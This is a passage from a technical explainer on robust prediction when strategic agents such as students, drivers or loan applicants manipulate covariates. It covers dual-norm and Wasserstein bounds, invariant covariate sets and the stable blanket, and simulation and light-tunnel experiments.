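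‖τ‖* = max { Σ_j τ_j δ_j : ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 }

The dual norm is the furthest the agent can move the prediction with a change of size 1. Its formula depends on how one measures size. For the predictor that uses all five covariates, the total effects are 1 and 0.574, which gives the following results for an agent who lowers the average prediction.

| Limit for each person | Dual norm | Largest fall | Deployment error |
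|---|---|---|---|
| Each change is at most b | Sum of the absolute total effects | 1.574b | 0.016 + 0.329b² |
| The root of the sum of squared changes is at most b | Root of the sum of squared total effects | 1.153b | 0.016 + 0.081b² |
| The absolute changes add up to at most b | Largest absolute total effect | b | 0.016 |

In the last row, the student can divide b between studying less and spoiling homework. Cutting study by one unit lowers the prediction by 1, while spoiling homework by one unit lowers it by only 0.574, so she only cuts study. Her mastery falls by as much as the prediction, and the predictor that uses all covariates remains the most accurate for every b. This assumes that a one-unit change in homework uses up as much of the limit as a one-unit change in study. If it used up less than 0.574 times as much, she would spoil her homework instead, and the whole shift would be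 bias.

The dual norm also appears in work on recourse, meaning advice to rejected applicants about what to change in order to be accepted. Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a bank that promises to approve a loan if the applicant saves a certain amount more. By the time she has saved it, her working hours may have fallen slightly and the bank's classifier may reject her again. For a linear causal model and a linear classifier, they prove that advice withstands every perturbation of size up to ε only if it raises the applicant's score above the threshold by at least ε times the dual norm of the classifier's weights, after tracing those weights through the causal effects. The perturbations may come from chance, misreporting or manipulation, and the formula is the same for all three because it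 covers the worst case.

### A bound that does not need the causal equations

A leader who doesn't know the equations can't compute total effects, but can still bound the shift from the steepness of the predictor and the distance that the data move. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

for all x and x′, where d is a distance between covariate values. For a linear predictor and a distance based on a norm, the smallest such L is the dual norm of the weights. For a predictor that takes the maximum of several linear functions, it is the largest of their dual norms, as *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) shows. A predictor with a jump, such as a decision tree, has no finite Lipschitz constant because crossing the threshold by a hair changes its output by the full height of the jump.

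The Wasserstein distance W(P, Q) measures how far apart two distributions P and Q are. If each distribution is a pile of sand, W(P, Q) is the smallest average distance that the grains of one pile have to travel to form the other. A Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around P contains all distributions Q with W(P, Q) ≤ ρ.

If the agent's environment lies in such a ball around the reference environment, the mean-prediction shift is at most Lρ in either direction. Suppose each case in the reference environment is matched with a case in the new one so that the average distance between matched cases is as small as possible. Each prediction then changes by at most L times the distance between the matched cases, and these distances average at most ρ. *A Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning Framework for Constrained Urban EV Dispatch* (2026), which applies the bound to the scheduling of electric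 vehicles, proves it using Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. Under this duality, W(P, Q) equals the largest difference in averages between P and Q that any function with Lipschitz constant 1 can have, so no tighter bound follows from L and the distance alone.

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) show in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that, for a convex function (one whose graph never bends downwards), the largest possible average over a Wasserstein ball exceeds the reference average by exactly Lρ. With a linear predictor, the agent can reach this maximum by moving everyone a distance ρ in the direction that raises the prediction fastest.

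For a curved predictor, the worst case may require a few people to move very far, which the ball allows because it limits only the average distance. Suppose f(x) = max(0, x), everybody starts at x = −10, and ρ = 1. If each person can move by at most 1, nobody's prediction changes. But if 1% of people move by 100 and the rest don't move, the average distance is still 1, and the average prediction rises from 0 to 0.9. As fewer people move further, with the average distance kept at 1, the rise approaches the bound of 1. A Wasserstein ball can therefore make a predictor look much more manipulable than it is when the agent faces a limit per person.

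The bound can also be loose because L reflects the steepest part of the predictor, and most people may be where it is flatter. Logistic regression passes a weighted sum of covariates through an S-shaped curve to give a probability p. The curve's slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.09 at p = 0.1, and even less below that. If an insurer estimates a 10% chance of a claim for most drivers, and those drivers want to lower the estimate, the Lipschitz bound is more than 2.7 times the reduction they can achieve.

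A tighter calculation is possible with the reference data and the predictor alone. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, state the general result behind it, called strong duality. For the ball used here, it says that the largest average prediction equals

min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + E_ref[ max over x′ of ( f(x′) − λ · d(X, x′) ) ] }

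One can read λ as a penalty per unit of distance that each person moves. For a given λ, the leader works out where each person would move if she maximised her prediction minus her total penalty, then chooses the λ that minimises the whole expression. If λ equals L, moving never increases this difference, and the expression reduces to the Lipschitz bound. A smaller λ can give a lower value. For an agent who wants low predictions, the leader applies the same formula to −f.

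All of these calculations need a radius that accounts for changes in one variable causing changes in others. In an example from Ehyaei and colleagues, raising education by 0.05 also raises income by 0.10, so if distance is the sum of the changes, the person moves 0.15, three times the original perturbation. A leader who set the radius equal to the original perturbation would leave out environments that the agent can bring about.

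A radius large enough to cover every shift the agent can make can leave the bound much too loose. In the student example, subtracting b from both X₁ and X₄ moves X₅ furthest, by 3.12b. If the distance between two students is their largest difference in any covariate, the ball needs a radius of 3.12b. The matching Lipschitz constant is the sum of the absolute weights, 0.988, so the bound on the shift is 3.08b, almost twice the true maximum of 1.574b. The bound is loose partly because the ball includes distributions in which earlier schooling has changed, which no student can bring about.

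The same approach can bound the error from above. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) explains that the expected loss anywhere in the ball is at most the reference loss plus the radius times the Lipschitz constant of the loss. This works for the absolute error |Y − f(X)|, but squared error becomes steeper without limit as errors grow, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant unless the errors are bounded. One can bound the square root of the MSE instead, because it obeys the triangle inequality. In the student example, changing homework by δ₄ changes the prediction error by 0.574δ₄, while changing study hours leaves the error as it was. The root MSE of the predictor that uses all covariates can therefore rise from 0.128 to at most 0.128 + 0.574b, whatever the agent's goal. At b = 1, the MSE is at most 0.492. The adversarial agent who adjusts homework according to the expected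 error reaches 0.455.

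## Which covariates stay reliable whatever the agent does?

In the student example, the agent can bias the predictor that uses all five covariates, but not the predictors that use only X₁ to X₃ or only X₁ and X₂. Those two smaller sets of covariates are invariant. A set S is invariant if the distribution of Y given the covariates in S, written X_S, is the same in every environment the agent can choose. Somebody who already knows X_S would then learn nothing more about Y by finding out which environment a case comes from. Kühne and colleagues write f_S for the conditional mean given an invariant set:

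f_S(x) = E[Y | X_S = x_S]

The leader can estimate this function in one environment and use it in all the others.

The direct causes of Y form an invariant set because the equation for Y, which the agent cannot replace, contains only them and random noise. In the student example, a given amount of study and earlier schooling leads to the same average mastery, whatever made the student study that much. Using only direct causes also stops the agent from gaming the predictor through consequences of Y, such as homework marks, because those are no longer inputs.

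If the equation adds the noise, as in the linear version of the example, the MSE of a predictor based on the direct causes equals the noise variance in every environment. In other models the MSE can vary across environments, as it does for the insurer who prices on a safety feature.

A direct cause is not always invariant on its own. Students with better earlier schooling study more, so hours of study also indicate how good a student's schooling was. Suppose every student now studies b fewer hours. A student who now studies x hours used to study x + b, so her schooling is probably better than x hours would have indicated before. Under the linear equations, a predictor that uses only hours of study would underestimate mastery by 0.68b at any number of hours. Including earlier schooling in the predictor removes this bias.

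### Reading invariance from the graph

A graph can show which sets are invariant without any calculation. A path is a chain of arrows connecting two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A collider is a variable where two arrows of the path meet head to head, like the homework mark X₄ in E → X₄ ← Y. The descendants of a variable are all the variables reachable from it by following arrows forwards.

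A set S blocks a path if it contains a non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider such that neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in S. If S blocks every path between E and Y, then S is invariant.

The homework mark is a collider because copying and mastery can both produce a good one. Among students with the same mark, those who copied more tend to have less mastery. A leader therefore needs to know how much copying goes on if they use either the mark or the prize X₅, which depends on the mark, but not if they ignore both.

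Three paths decide the matter in the student example:

- S blocks E → X₁ → Y only if it contains hours of study, X₁.
- Once S contains X₁, it blocks E → X₁ ← X₂ → Y only if it also contains earlier schooling, X₂.
- S blocks E → X₄ ← Y only if it contains neither homework, X₄, nor the prize, X₅.

Any set that meets these conditions also blocks the remaining paths, whether or not it includes the test result X₃. The graph therefore guarantees invariance for only two of the 32 possible sets of covariates, {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, X₂, X₃}.

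### Building the stable blanket

Without an agent, the leader would want to use the Markov blanket of Y, the smallest set of covariates that, once known, leaves the others with no further information about Y. If the graph has no cycles or hidden variables, the blanket consists of Y's direct causes, its children (the variables Y directly affects) and the children's other direct causes. In the example, the blanket is X₁ to X₄, because the prize gives no further information about Y once the homework mark is known.

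The Markov blanket gives the lowest error within a single environment, but it contains homework and so is not invariant. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, introduced the stable blanket, which keeps as much of this information as invariance allows. One can build it in three steps:

1. Mark every child of Y that the agent can alter. In the example this is X₄. The agent can also alter X₁, but X₁ is a cause of Y and not a child.
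2. Remove the marked children and all their descendants, here X₄ and X₅. Kühne and colleagues call these the forbidden descendants of Y.
3. Take the Markov blanket of Y in the graph that is left. It contains the direct causes X₁ and X₂ and the remaining child X₃.

The resulting set of covariates can be smaller than the Markov blanket minus the forbidden descendants. If parents' help with homework affected only homework, it would be in the Markov blanket because it helps to interpret the homework mark. Once the school ignores that mark, parents' help carries no information about mastery, so it drops out too.

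The stable blanket can still contain covariates that the agent controls, even ones that don't cause Y. Suppose the test result also depends on how long the student slept the night before, which she can decide. A poor result after a sleepless night is weaker evidence of low mastery than one after a good night's sleep. Sleep joins the stable blanket because it is another cause of the test result, and a school that records it can correct for it. If the school doesn't record it, the student can in effect alter the test result directly, and the school has to drop the test.

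The leader may know only the graph that produced the training data, while the agent can add arrows to it after deployment. By Lemma 4 of Kühne and colleagues, the stable blanket stays the same if the new graph has no cycles and the new inputs to the agent's equations include neither Y nor any forbidden descendant. New arrows point only into covariates that the agent can change, so none points into a child of Y that the leader has kept. Because the new arrows start outside the forbidden descendants, they can't make any other variable a descendant of homework. The stable blanket is therefore still X₁ to X₃ even if the student bases her copying on her hours of study and her test result.

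Suppose, in the sleep example, that the student sees her homework mark before the night of the test and sleeps less if the mark was good. Homework now affects sleep and, through it, the test result. Her hours of sleep are therefore evidence about the mark, and what the mark indicates about mastery depends on how much she copied. A school that took the stable blanket from the old graph would predict from sleep and the test result, which would in general no longer be an invariant set.

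### Why the stable blanket does at least as well as the direct causes

f_SB is the conditional mean given the stable blanket, and f_PA is the conditional mean given the direct causes, called parents in graph theory. In every environment the agent can choose, f_SB has the lowest error of all predictors that don't use the forbidden descendants (Kühne and colleagues, Lemma 2).

The proof starts from a larger invariant set, which contains all covariates except the forbidden descendants. Given the stable blanket, the other covariates in this set carry no information about Y, so the conditional mean given the whole set is f_SB in every environment. No function of these covariates has a lower expected loss than the conditional mean. Since the set includes the direct causes, the error of f_SB is never higher than that of f_PA. In the student example, adding the test result roughly halves the MSE.

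Pfister and colleagues had proved that the stable blanket minimises the MSE among regressions that carry over to new environments. Kühne and colleagues describe this as a result about average error among invariant sets. Lemma 2 holds in each environment separately and also covers predictors that are not conditional means given an invariant set.

The lemma isn't enough to compare the predictors' deployment errors, because the agent may choose different environments in response to different predictors. A predictor that has lower error in every environment can still have higher error in deployment if it provokes a more damaging response. Theorem 3 shows that the deployment error of f_SB is at most that of f_PA if the agent is adversarial or wants to move the average prediction, possibly at a cost.

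For the adversarial agent, this follows directly from Lemma 2. If f_SB has an error no higher than that of f_PA in every environment, its largest error is no higher either. For the agent who moves the average, the proof has to show that both predictors produce the same response:

1. Both predictors are conditional means given an invariant set, so their average prediction equals the average outcome in every environment: E_e[f_PA(X)] = E_e[f_SB(X)] = E_e[Y].
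2. The agent's utility is E_e[α + βf(X) − c_e(X)], and the cost c_e doesn't depend on the predictor. With either predictor the utility is therefore α + βE_e[Y] − E_e[c_e(X)].
3. The agent ranks all environments in the same way for both predictors and has the same best responses.
4. In each of these environments, f_SB has an error at most as high as f_PA, by Lemma 2.

Because these averages are equal, both predictors have the same manipulability. A school that adds the supervised test to its predictor reduces the predictor's error without giving students another way to shift its average output.

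The argument depends on the agent caring about the average prediction, not the spread of predictions around it. Example 9 of Kühne and colleagues shows how the order can reverse otherwise. One can picture X₁ as a device that either every car has or no car has. The device lowers the share of drivers who file a claim from half to a third, but it also gives a warning, X₂, for exactly those drivers who will file one. The direct cause of a claim is X₁, and the stable blanket is {X₁, X₂}. Suppose the premium is proportional to the square of the estimated risk, so that drivers want a low average squared prediction.

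| | No device | Device |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared prediction of f_PA | 0.250 | 0.111 |
| Average squared prediction of f_SB | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| MSE of f_PA | 0.250 | 0.222 |
| MSE of f_SB | 0.250 | 0 |

If the insurer uses f_PA, the device lowers every driver's estimate from 1/2 to 1/3, so drivers choose it and the MSE is 0.222. If the insurer uses f_SB, a third of the drivers with the device get an estimate of 1 and the rest get 0. The average estimate is still 1/3, but the average square rises to 0.333, so drivers refuse the device. The insurer doesn't receive the warnings that would have made its predictor perfect, and its MSE is 0.250.

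This example has no forbidden descendants, so f_SB has the lowest error of all predictors in either environment. It is also the best choice against an adversarial agent. The best predictor therefore depends on the agent's objective, even for a leader who knows the full graph.

### Can the excluded covariates still help?

Lemma 2 does not establish whether a predictor that uses the forbidden descendants could be better. Theorem 5 shows that if the agent can intervene strongly enough, no predictor has a lower worst-case error over 𝓔 than f_SB.

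One version of the assumption requires that, for every environment, there is another in which pure noise replaces every child of Y that the agent can alter, while all other equations stay the same. It also requires a graph in which the agent can directly alter any child of Y that is a descendant of another child it can alter. The student example meets this second requirement because the test result is not a descendant of homework. It would meet the first if students could hand in homework with random marks.

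The proof compares a rival predictor with f_SB in pairs of environments. Each pair consists of an environment e and a version of it, e′, in which homework marks are random. In e′ the marks and the prize carry no information about mastery, so f_SB is the best possible predictor there and the rival's error is at least as high. f_SB has the same error in e and e′, since it doesn't use homework and everything it does use is unchanged. So for every environment e, the rival's error in e′ is at least as high as f_SB's error in e.

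A more general version of the assumption drops the condition on the graph. It requires only that some environment e′ keeps the distribution of the stable blanket the same as in e and makes the forbidden descendants uninformative about Y, given the other covariates. It is enough for the agent to be able to bring the forbidden descendants arbitrarily close to uninformative, for example because it can add as much noise as it likes.

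Kühne and colleagues consider the first version plausible for some health data. The causal children of a patient's state of health might be sensor readings and questionnaires, and manipulating one doesn't affect the others. The assumption fails when the agent can make only small changes. If a student can spoil her homework by at most b, the mark still indicates mastery in every environment. The predictor with all five covariates therefore has a lower error than f_SB in the linear example when b is small, even against an adversarial agent.

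The condition on the graph also matters, as Example 7 shows. Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent controls a switch, X₂, which it may set according to Y. The other covariate, X₁, is a reading of Y that is exact when the switch is at 0 and wrong with probability p < 1/2 when the switch is at 1. The switch is a child of Y that the agent can alter, and the reading is a descendant of the switch. The stable blanket is therefore empty, so f_SB always predicts 1/2 and has an MSE of 0.25.

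A leader can do better by predicting the reading itself when the switch is at 0 and, when the switch is at 1, predicting 1 − p if the reading is 1 and p if it is 0. The MSE is then p(1 − p) times the share of cases with the switch at 1. With p = 0.1 it is at most 0.09, so this predictor beats f_SB in every environment. It uses the switch only to judge how precise the reading is, and not as evidence about Y, because the agent could fake that evidence.

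The student example shows the same effect if the jury that awards the prize also interviews the students, so that the prize is X₅ = 1.3X₄ + 0.5Y + 0.2ε₅. The school can subtract 1.3 times the homework mark from the prize. The remainder, 0.5Y + 0.2ε₅, depends on mastery in the same way however much the students copy. Adding it to the predictor with X₁ to X₃ would lower the MSE from 0.083 to 0.055 in every environment. Kühne and colleagues use this kind of subtraction to prove that, for squared error, every graph that violates the condition has a causal model in which another predictor beats f_SB in every environment.

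Such a predictor isn't always safe, though. Example 8 has the same graph as Example 7, but Y is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. When the switch is at 1, X₁ shows whether Y is at least 0. When it is at 0, X₁ is a coin toss. A leader might predict 0 when the switch is at 0 and otherwise −1 or 1/2, depending on X₁. In the training environment this gives an MSE of 1/4, compared with 2/3 for always predicting 0. But if the agent sets the switch to 1 only when Y is 0, the MSE rises to 3/4, while always predicting 0 still gives 2/3.

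In Example 7 the reading is useful at both positions of the switch, but in Example 8 the agent can turn it off. The two examples have the same graph, so the leader can't tell them apart from the graph alone. Kühne and colleagues use Example 8 to criticise a method by Adarsh Subbaswamy, Peter Schulam and Suchi Saria, which searches a wider family of predictors that includes f_SB and keeps the one with the lowest error on training data. In Example 8, that would be the predictor with the higher worst-case error.

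### Finding invariant sets without the graph

A leader who doesn't know the graph can search for invariant sets in past data, as Peters and colleagues did to find causes. The data must come from at least two environments. For each set S, the leader tests whether Y is independent of the environment given X_S.

In every environment of the small example X₁ → Y → X₂, three quarters of the students who took the course master the material. Among those who pass the test, 79% master it in environment 1, 68% in environment 2 and 61% in environment 3. With enough students, a test of invariance would keep the course as a covariate and reject the test result.

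Kühne and colleagues list several ways to run such a test when there are many covariates. One is to predict Y from X_S in the pooled data and check whether the average prediction error differs between environments. A second is to check whether adding the environment to X_S improves the prediction of Y, and a third is to check whether adding Y to X_S improves the prediction of the environment. A fourth is to predict both Y and the environment from X_S and check whether the two prediction errors are correlated. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the set is invariant. The leader keeps all sets whose p-value is above a threshold such as 0.05. A set can pass because it is invariant or because there are too few data to show that it isn't.

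The number of sets doubles with each added covariate. Seven covariates give 128 sets, but thirty give more than a billion, so the leader may first have to discard covariates that barely help to predict Y.

From the sets that pass, the leader can choose the one with the lowest error on held-out data. Lemma 2 supports this choice if the only independences in the data are those that the graph implies. In that case, no invariant set contains a forbidden descendant, so none can predict better than the stable blanket. In the student example, the leader would compare {X₁, X₂} with {X₁, X₂, X₃} and choose the larger set.

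Relying on one set is risky because a single mistaken test can decide the result. Pfister and colleagues therefore developed stabilised regression, which averages the predictions from many sets and gives weight only to those that are both invariant and predictive. They illustrate the purpose of the method with a simple model:

- X₁ is noise.
- Y = X₁ + noise.
- X₂ = Y + I + noise.

The noise terms are independent with variance 1, and I is constant within each environment but differs between them. Ordinary regression on the pooled data gives X₂ a weight of 1/(2 + v), where v is the variance of I across the training environments. The weight shrinks as v grows but never reaches zero. If v is 2 and I averages zero in training, the weight is 1/4, and the MSE in a new environment with I = c is 0.625 + c²/16. Regression on X₁ alone has an MSE of 1 in every environment. The pooled regression is therefore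 more accurate for small shifts but less accurate once c exceeds about 2.4, and its error grows without limit as c increases.

Pfister and colleagues built the method for biology. They took 315 measurements of protein levels for 3,939 genes in the livers of mice on a low-fat or high-fat diet, and treated each diet as an environment. The outcome was the protein level of a gene known to help produce cholesterol. Many of the genes the method selected belong to the known cholesterol pathway or an adjacent one. The method also separated genes whose relation to the outcome was the same on both diets from genes whose relation changed.

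Kühne and colleagues adapted the method to yes-or-no outcomes and call the result stabilised classification. It first keeps the sets that pass the invariance test and finds the most predictive among them. It then scores that set on many random resamples of the training data and uses a low percentile of these scores as the threshold that other sets must reach. The final prediction is the plain average of the predictions from all sets that pass both filters.

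None of these methods can detect a change that hasn't happened yet. Suppose the schools in the training data differ only in how much their students study, and nobody copies homework. The relation between homework and mastery is then the same in every school, and all five covariates together pass the test. They also predict best, so the leader deploys the predictor that students can game by copying. More data from the same schools wouldn't help. The leader could foresee the problem only with data from environments where homework marks had already become less reliable, or by knowing from another source that students can copy.

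Even when a set of covariates is truly invariant, so that the conditional mean is the same function whatever the agent does, the leader can learn that function from the training data only at covariate values that occur in them. If the agent moves X₁ far outside its past range, the leader has to extrapolate, and invariance doesn't determine how.

### Invariant functions instead of invariant sets

A leader can search for an invariant function of the covariates instead of an invariant set. Invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, is the best-known method for this. It learns a transformation of the covariates such that the same predictor, applied to the transformed covariates, is optimal in every training environment.

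How much this requires depends on the loss. Example 11 of Kühne and colleagues, the small model with the course and the unreliable test, measures loss by the share of wrong classifications. In environments 1 to 3, most students who pass the test have mastered the material, and most who fail it have not. The best rule based on the test result is therefore the same in all three, and the method may accept the result as invariant even though the shares who have mastered the material differ. In environment 8, that rule is usually wrong, and only 32% of those who pass have mastered the material. The problem would have shown up under squared error, because the best prediction would then be the share itself.

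A better loss doesn't remove the difficulty in Example 12. It extends the earlier example with two environments and the predictor f(x) = (x₁ − x₂)/3. Y is noise with variance 1, and in training the environment shifts both covariates by the same amount δ:

- X₁ = Y + ε₁ + δ
- X₂ = ε₂ + δ

The difference X₁ − X₂ doesn't contain δ, so the errors of f have the same distribution in every training environment, with an MSE of 2/3. So f looks invariant in any test of the function on training data, and it has a lower MSE than f_SB, which always predicts 0 here because the stable blanket is empty.

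After deployment, however, the agent can change the two covariates separately. If it replaces X₁ with independent noise of mean 0 and variance 1 and leaves X₂ unchanged, the MSE becomes 1 + (2 + δ²)/9, which is 4 for δ = 5, while the MSE of f_SB stays at 1. A search for invariant sets would have avoided the mistake by rejecting every set that contains X₁. The conditional mean of Y given both covariates is (x₁ − δ)/2, which differs between training environments, and the same holds given X₁ alone.

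The function f is the better choice if the leader knows that the shifts will always affect both covariates equally. Anchor regression, another statistical method, has the lowest worst-case error for a particular class of bounded shifts. Invariant sets protect against a wider range of interventions, but they give up the accuracy that knowledge of the shifts would allow. Kühne and colleagues also prefer them because an auditor can see at once which covariates a predictor uses, and the leader needs to measure only those.

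### Hidden common causes

The guarantees above assume that the leader measures every common cause of the variables in the graph. Suppose that motivation, which the school doesn't measure, increases both hours of study and mastery. When students change their hours in response to the predictor, hours of study no longer indicate motivation as they used to, so the direct causes that the school measures are not invariant. Leaving out hours of study doesn't help, because students can still change their mastery by studying more or less. The graph therefore doesn't guarantee invariance for any set of covariates.

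In other cases an invariant set still exists but is harder to find. In *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles*, Xiang (2026) draws a two-headed arrow between two variables that share a hidden cause. The Markov blanket can then include covariates that are linked to Y only through a chain of such arrows. To obtain an invariant set, one removes at least one covariate, together with its descendants, from each path from E to Y on which every covariate is a collider. The removed covariate must not cause Y, even indirectly, and must have no ordinary arrow to its neighbours on the path. The Markov blanket of Y in the remaining graph is invariant, and Xiang calls it a stable frontier.

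Removing different covariates can lead to different frontiers. In an example by Xiang with eight covariates, one choice gives {X₁, X₃, X₄, X₅, X₈} and another gives {X₁, X₅, X₆, X₇}. Kühne and colleagues prove that a weaker form of Lemma 2 still holds. Each frontier gives the lowest error in every environment among predictors that use only the covariates left after that removal, but the lemma doesn't establish which frontier has lower error when the removals differ.

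Kühne and colleagues use an example with three covariates to show that the graph may not determine which frontier is better. X₁ is aY plus noise, the agent shifts X₂, and X₃ is X₂ plus noise. One hidden variable links X₁ with X₂, and another links Y with X₃. Removing X₂ and its descendant X₃ leaves the frontier {X₁}, which has an MSE of 1/(1 + a²). Removing X₁ instead leaves the frontier {X₂, X₃}, which has an MSE of 0.75. {X₁} is therefore much better when a = 2 (MSE 0.20) and slightly worse when a = 0.5 (MSE 0.80). The full set of three covariates is not invariant, but a function of X₁ and X₃ − X₂ is, and it has a lower MSE than either frontier, 0.19 for a = 2 and 0.63 for a = 0.5.

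*Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) handles hidden causes in linear models differently, by requiring the average product of the prediction error and each covariate to be the same in every environment. The true causal coefficients meet this requirement if the environments differ only in the amount of noise affecting the covariates. An agent who shifts a covariate or makes it depend on new inputs changes more than the noise, so this justification would not cover most of the responses the prediction-intervention game allows.

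## What did simulations and a physical test find?

The theorems about invariant sets apply to a leader who knows the causal graph and the exact conditional mean. A real leader may have the wrong graph and must estimate the conditional mean from a limited number of cases. Kühne and colleagues therefore ran the game in two simulations and on a physical device.

### A neural network plays the agent

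Both simulations use the five-covariate graph from the student example, and the agent can again change X₁ and X₄ by up to b each. One simulation uses the linear equations given earlier. The other uses curved ones, in which tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1:

- X₂ = ε₂
- X₁ = 0.8 tanh(X₂) + 0.6X₂ + 0.3ε₁ + δ₁
- Y = sin(X₁) + 0.8X₂ + 0.5X₁X₂ + 0.4ε_Y
- X₃ = tanh(1.2Y) + 0.45Y² + 0.5ε₃
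- X₄ = 2.1 tanh(Y) + 0.9Y + 0.55X₂ + 0.15YX₂ + 0.2ε₄ + δ₄
- X₅ = 1.5 tanh(X₄) + 0.75X₄ + 0.35X₄² + 0.2ε₅

The agent consists of two small neural networks. One takes X₂ and ε₁ as inputs and outputs δ₁, and the other takes Y, X₂ and ε₄ and outputs δ₄. Both outputs are limited to values between −b and b. Kühne and colleagues train the two networks together against a fixed predictor for 2,000 steps on fresh simulated cases. They repeat the training from five random starting points and keep the pair of networks that best achieves the agent's objective on 10,000 further cases.

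An adversarial agent trains to maximise the leader's MSE, and a second kind of agent trains to minimise the average prediction. For both, the simulations measure the leader's MSE on another 10,000 cases, averaged over 10 runs, but not the shift in the average prediction.

This agent is much better informed than a driver or a borrower, because its training uses the exact effect of every small change on all later variables and on the prediction. But such training can settle on a response that isn't the best, so apart from sampling error, the MSE measured for the adversarial agent is a lower limit on the worst case.

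Each of the leader's three predictors uses a different set of covariates: the direct causes (X₁ and X₂), the stable blanket (X₁ to X₃) or all five. In the linear simulation, the predictors are the exact conditional means. In the nonlinear simulation, the leader estimates each conditional mean with a larger neural network trained on 50,000 cases.

### The error curves

The linear simulation matches the pattern already calculated from the equations. As b increases, the MSE stays flat for the predictors that use the direct causes or the stable blanket, and it is lower for the stable blanket. The predictor that uses all five covariates starts with the lowest MSE, but its MSE climbs steeply with b. Since the equations already gave this pattern, the simulation mainly checks that the trained agent finds the harmful responses.

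The nonlinear simulation gives the same order, but the curves for the two invariant sets now rise a little with b. To see why, write the leader's estimate as

f̂_S(x) = f_S(x) + Δ(x)

where f_S is again the conditional mean given an invariant set S and Δ is the regression error, the amount by which the estimate is off at x. The usual split of the MSE then becomes

E_e[(Y − f̂_S(X))²] = E_e[Var(Y | X_S)] + E_e[Δ(X)²]

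The agent can change the averages of Var(Y | X_S) and Δ by changing how often each value of X_S occurs, but it can't change the functions themselves.

The variance for the direct causes is 0.16 everywhere, as in the linear model, so any rise in that predictor's MSE must come from regression error. Kühne and colleagues computed both terms for the stable blanket and found that the variance term accounts for about 80% of the rise in MSE between b = 0.25 and b = 1 for both kinds of agent.

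The variance changes because X₃ predicts Y better at some values of Y than at others. Apart from noise, X₃ follows the curve tanh(1.2Y) + 0.45Y², which has its lowest point near Y = −0.7. Around that point X₃ barely changes with Y, so it is little help in estimating Y. The agent usually lowers X₁, which moves Y towards values where X₃ is less informative. It doesn't always lower X₁ because the equations are nonlinear and the effect of X₁ on Y sometimes reverses. At X₁ = −2 and X₂ = −1.5, for example, raising X₁ lowers Y.

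Most of the stable blanket's extra error is a loss of precision that more training data would not restore. An agent who only wants low predictions causes this loss as a side effect. The stable blanket still has a lower MSE than the direct causes at every b.

Kühne and colleagues also let the agent choose δ₄ after seeing X₁ and X₃, which adds two arrows to the graph. The comparison between the predictors did not change. A calculation for the linear model suggests that this information helps even an adversarial agent only a little. With it, the agent knows the exact error of the five-covariate predictor in each case before changing X₄, so it can always push the prediction further in the wrong direction. At b = 1, the MSE is then 0.463, compared with 0.455 when the agent has to guess part of the error.

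### Regression errors that an agent can exploit

Regression errors matter more when an agent chooses the environment, because a leader may have very few past cases like those the agent will produce. Suppose an insurer sets prices by the number of safety features in a car, and these features cause all the differences in claim rates between cars. Of the 10,000 cars in its records, only 20 have five features. If the true claim rate for such cars is 5%, there is a 36% chance that none of these 20 drivers filed a claim, in which case the insurer would estimate the rate as zero.

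On past data, this mistake affects only 0.2% of the cars and adds just 0.000005 to the MSE. But drivers who compare quotes will notice that five features reduce the premium to zero. If they all install five, the claim rate falls to 5% while the average estimate falls to zero. The MSE is then 0.0500, compared with 0.0475 for a correct estimate, and an insurer who charges in proportion to estimated risk has no revenue.

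The number of safety features is an invariant set here, so the example shows a limit of the earlier guarantee. With an estimated predictor, the average prediction is

E_e[f̂_S(X)] = E_e[Y] + E_e[Δ(X)]

The average prediction equals the average outcome only if the regression errors cancel. An agent who wants low predictions gains by moving cases to where Δ is negative, and that part of the shift is gaming. Theorem 3, which compares the stable blanket with the direct causes, assumes that both predictors have the same average in every environment. This is only approximately true for estimated predictors.

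Kühne and colleagues trained the nonlinear predictors on 1,000, 4,000 and 50,000 cases and tested each against an agent who minimises the average prediction. With more training cases, the error curves became flatter for the predictors based on the direct causes and on the stable blanket. The five-covariate predictor remained sensitive to b because the agent changes the relation between X₄ and Y itself, and this change cannot be learned from more data collected before deployment.

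This risk depends on how many cases resemble the ones the agent will produce, so the total number of cases is a poor guide to it. If the insurer had records of 1,000 cars with five safety features, its estimate of their claim rate would have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, no matter how many other cars it had insured.

### The light tunnel

The physical test uses the light tunnel from *The Causal Chambers* (2024), a device that Juan Gamella, Jonas Peters and Peter Bühlmann introduced for testing methods on real measurements. A lamp with adjustable red, green and blue brightness shines on three pairs of sensors. Each pair has one sensor for infrared and one for visible light. Light reaches the third pair through two polarisers, filters that dim it when one turns relative to the other. Turning one by 30° from alignment lets 75% of the light through, and turning it by 84° lets about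 1% through. A small infrared LED above the third pair can add light there. Neither the polarisers nor the LED affects the first two pairs.

Kühne and colleagues generate each case in three steps:

1. They draw the three colour settings at random and measure infrared light at the first pair. The outcome Y is 1 if the reading exceeds 12,500 and 0 otherwise.
2. They set the LED and the second polariser according to Y. The environment determines how.
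3. They measure again with the same colours. The covariates are the three colour settings and the four readings from the second and third pairs.

In the training environments and the reference environment, the LED is off and the polariser is at 0° when Y = 0. The settings for Y = 1 are as follows.

| Environment | LED setting when Y = 1 | Polariser angle when Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 0 | 0° |
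| Second training environment | 20 | 50° |
| Third training environment | 8 | 20° |
| Reference environment | 12 | 30° |

The LED raises the infrared reading at the third pair, and turning the polariser lowers it. The LED has the larger effect in the training data, so a high reading is strong evidence that Y = 1. This reading corresponds to the homework mark in the student example.

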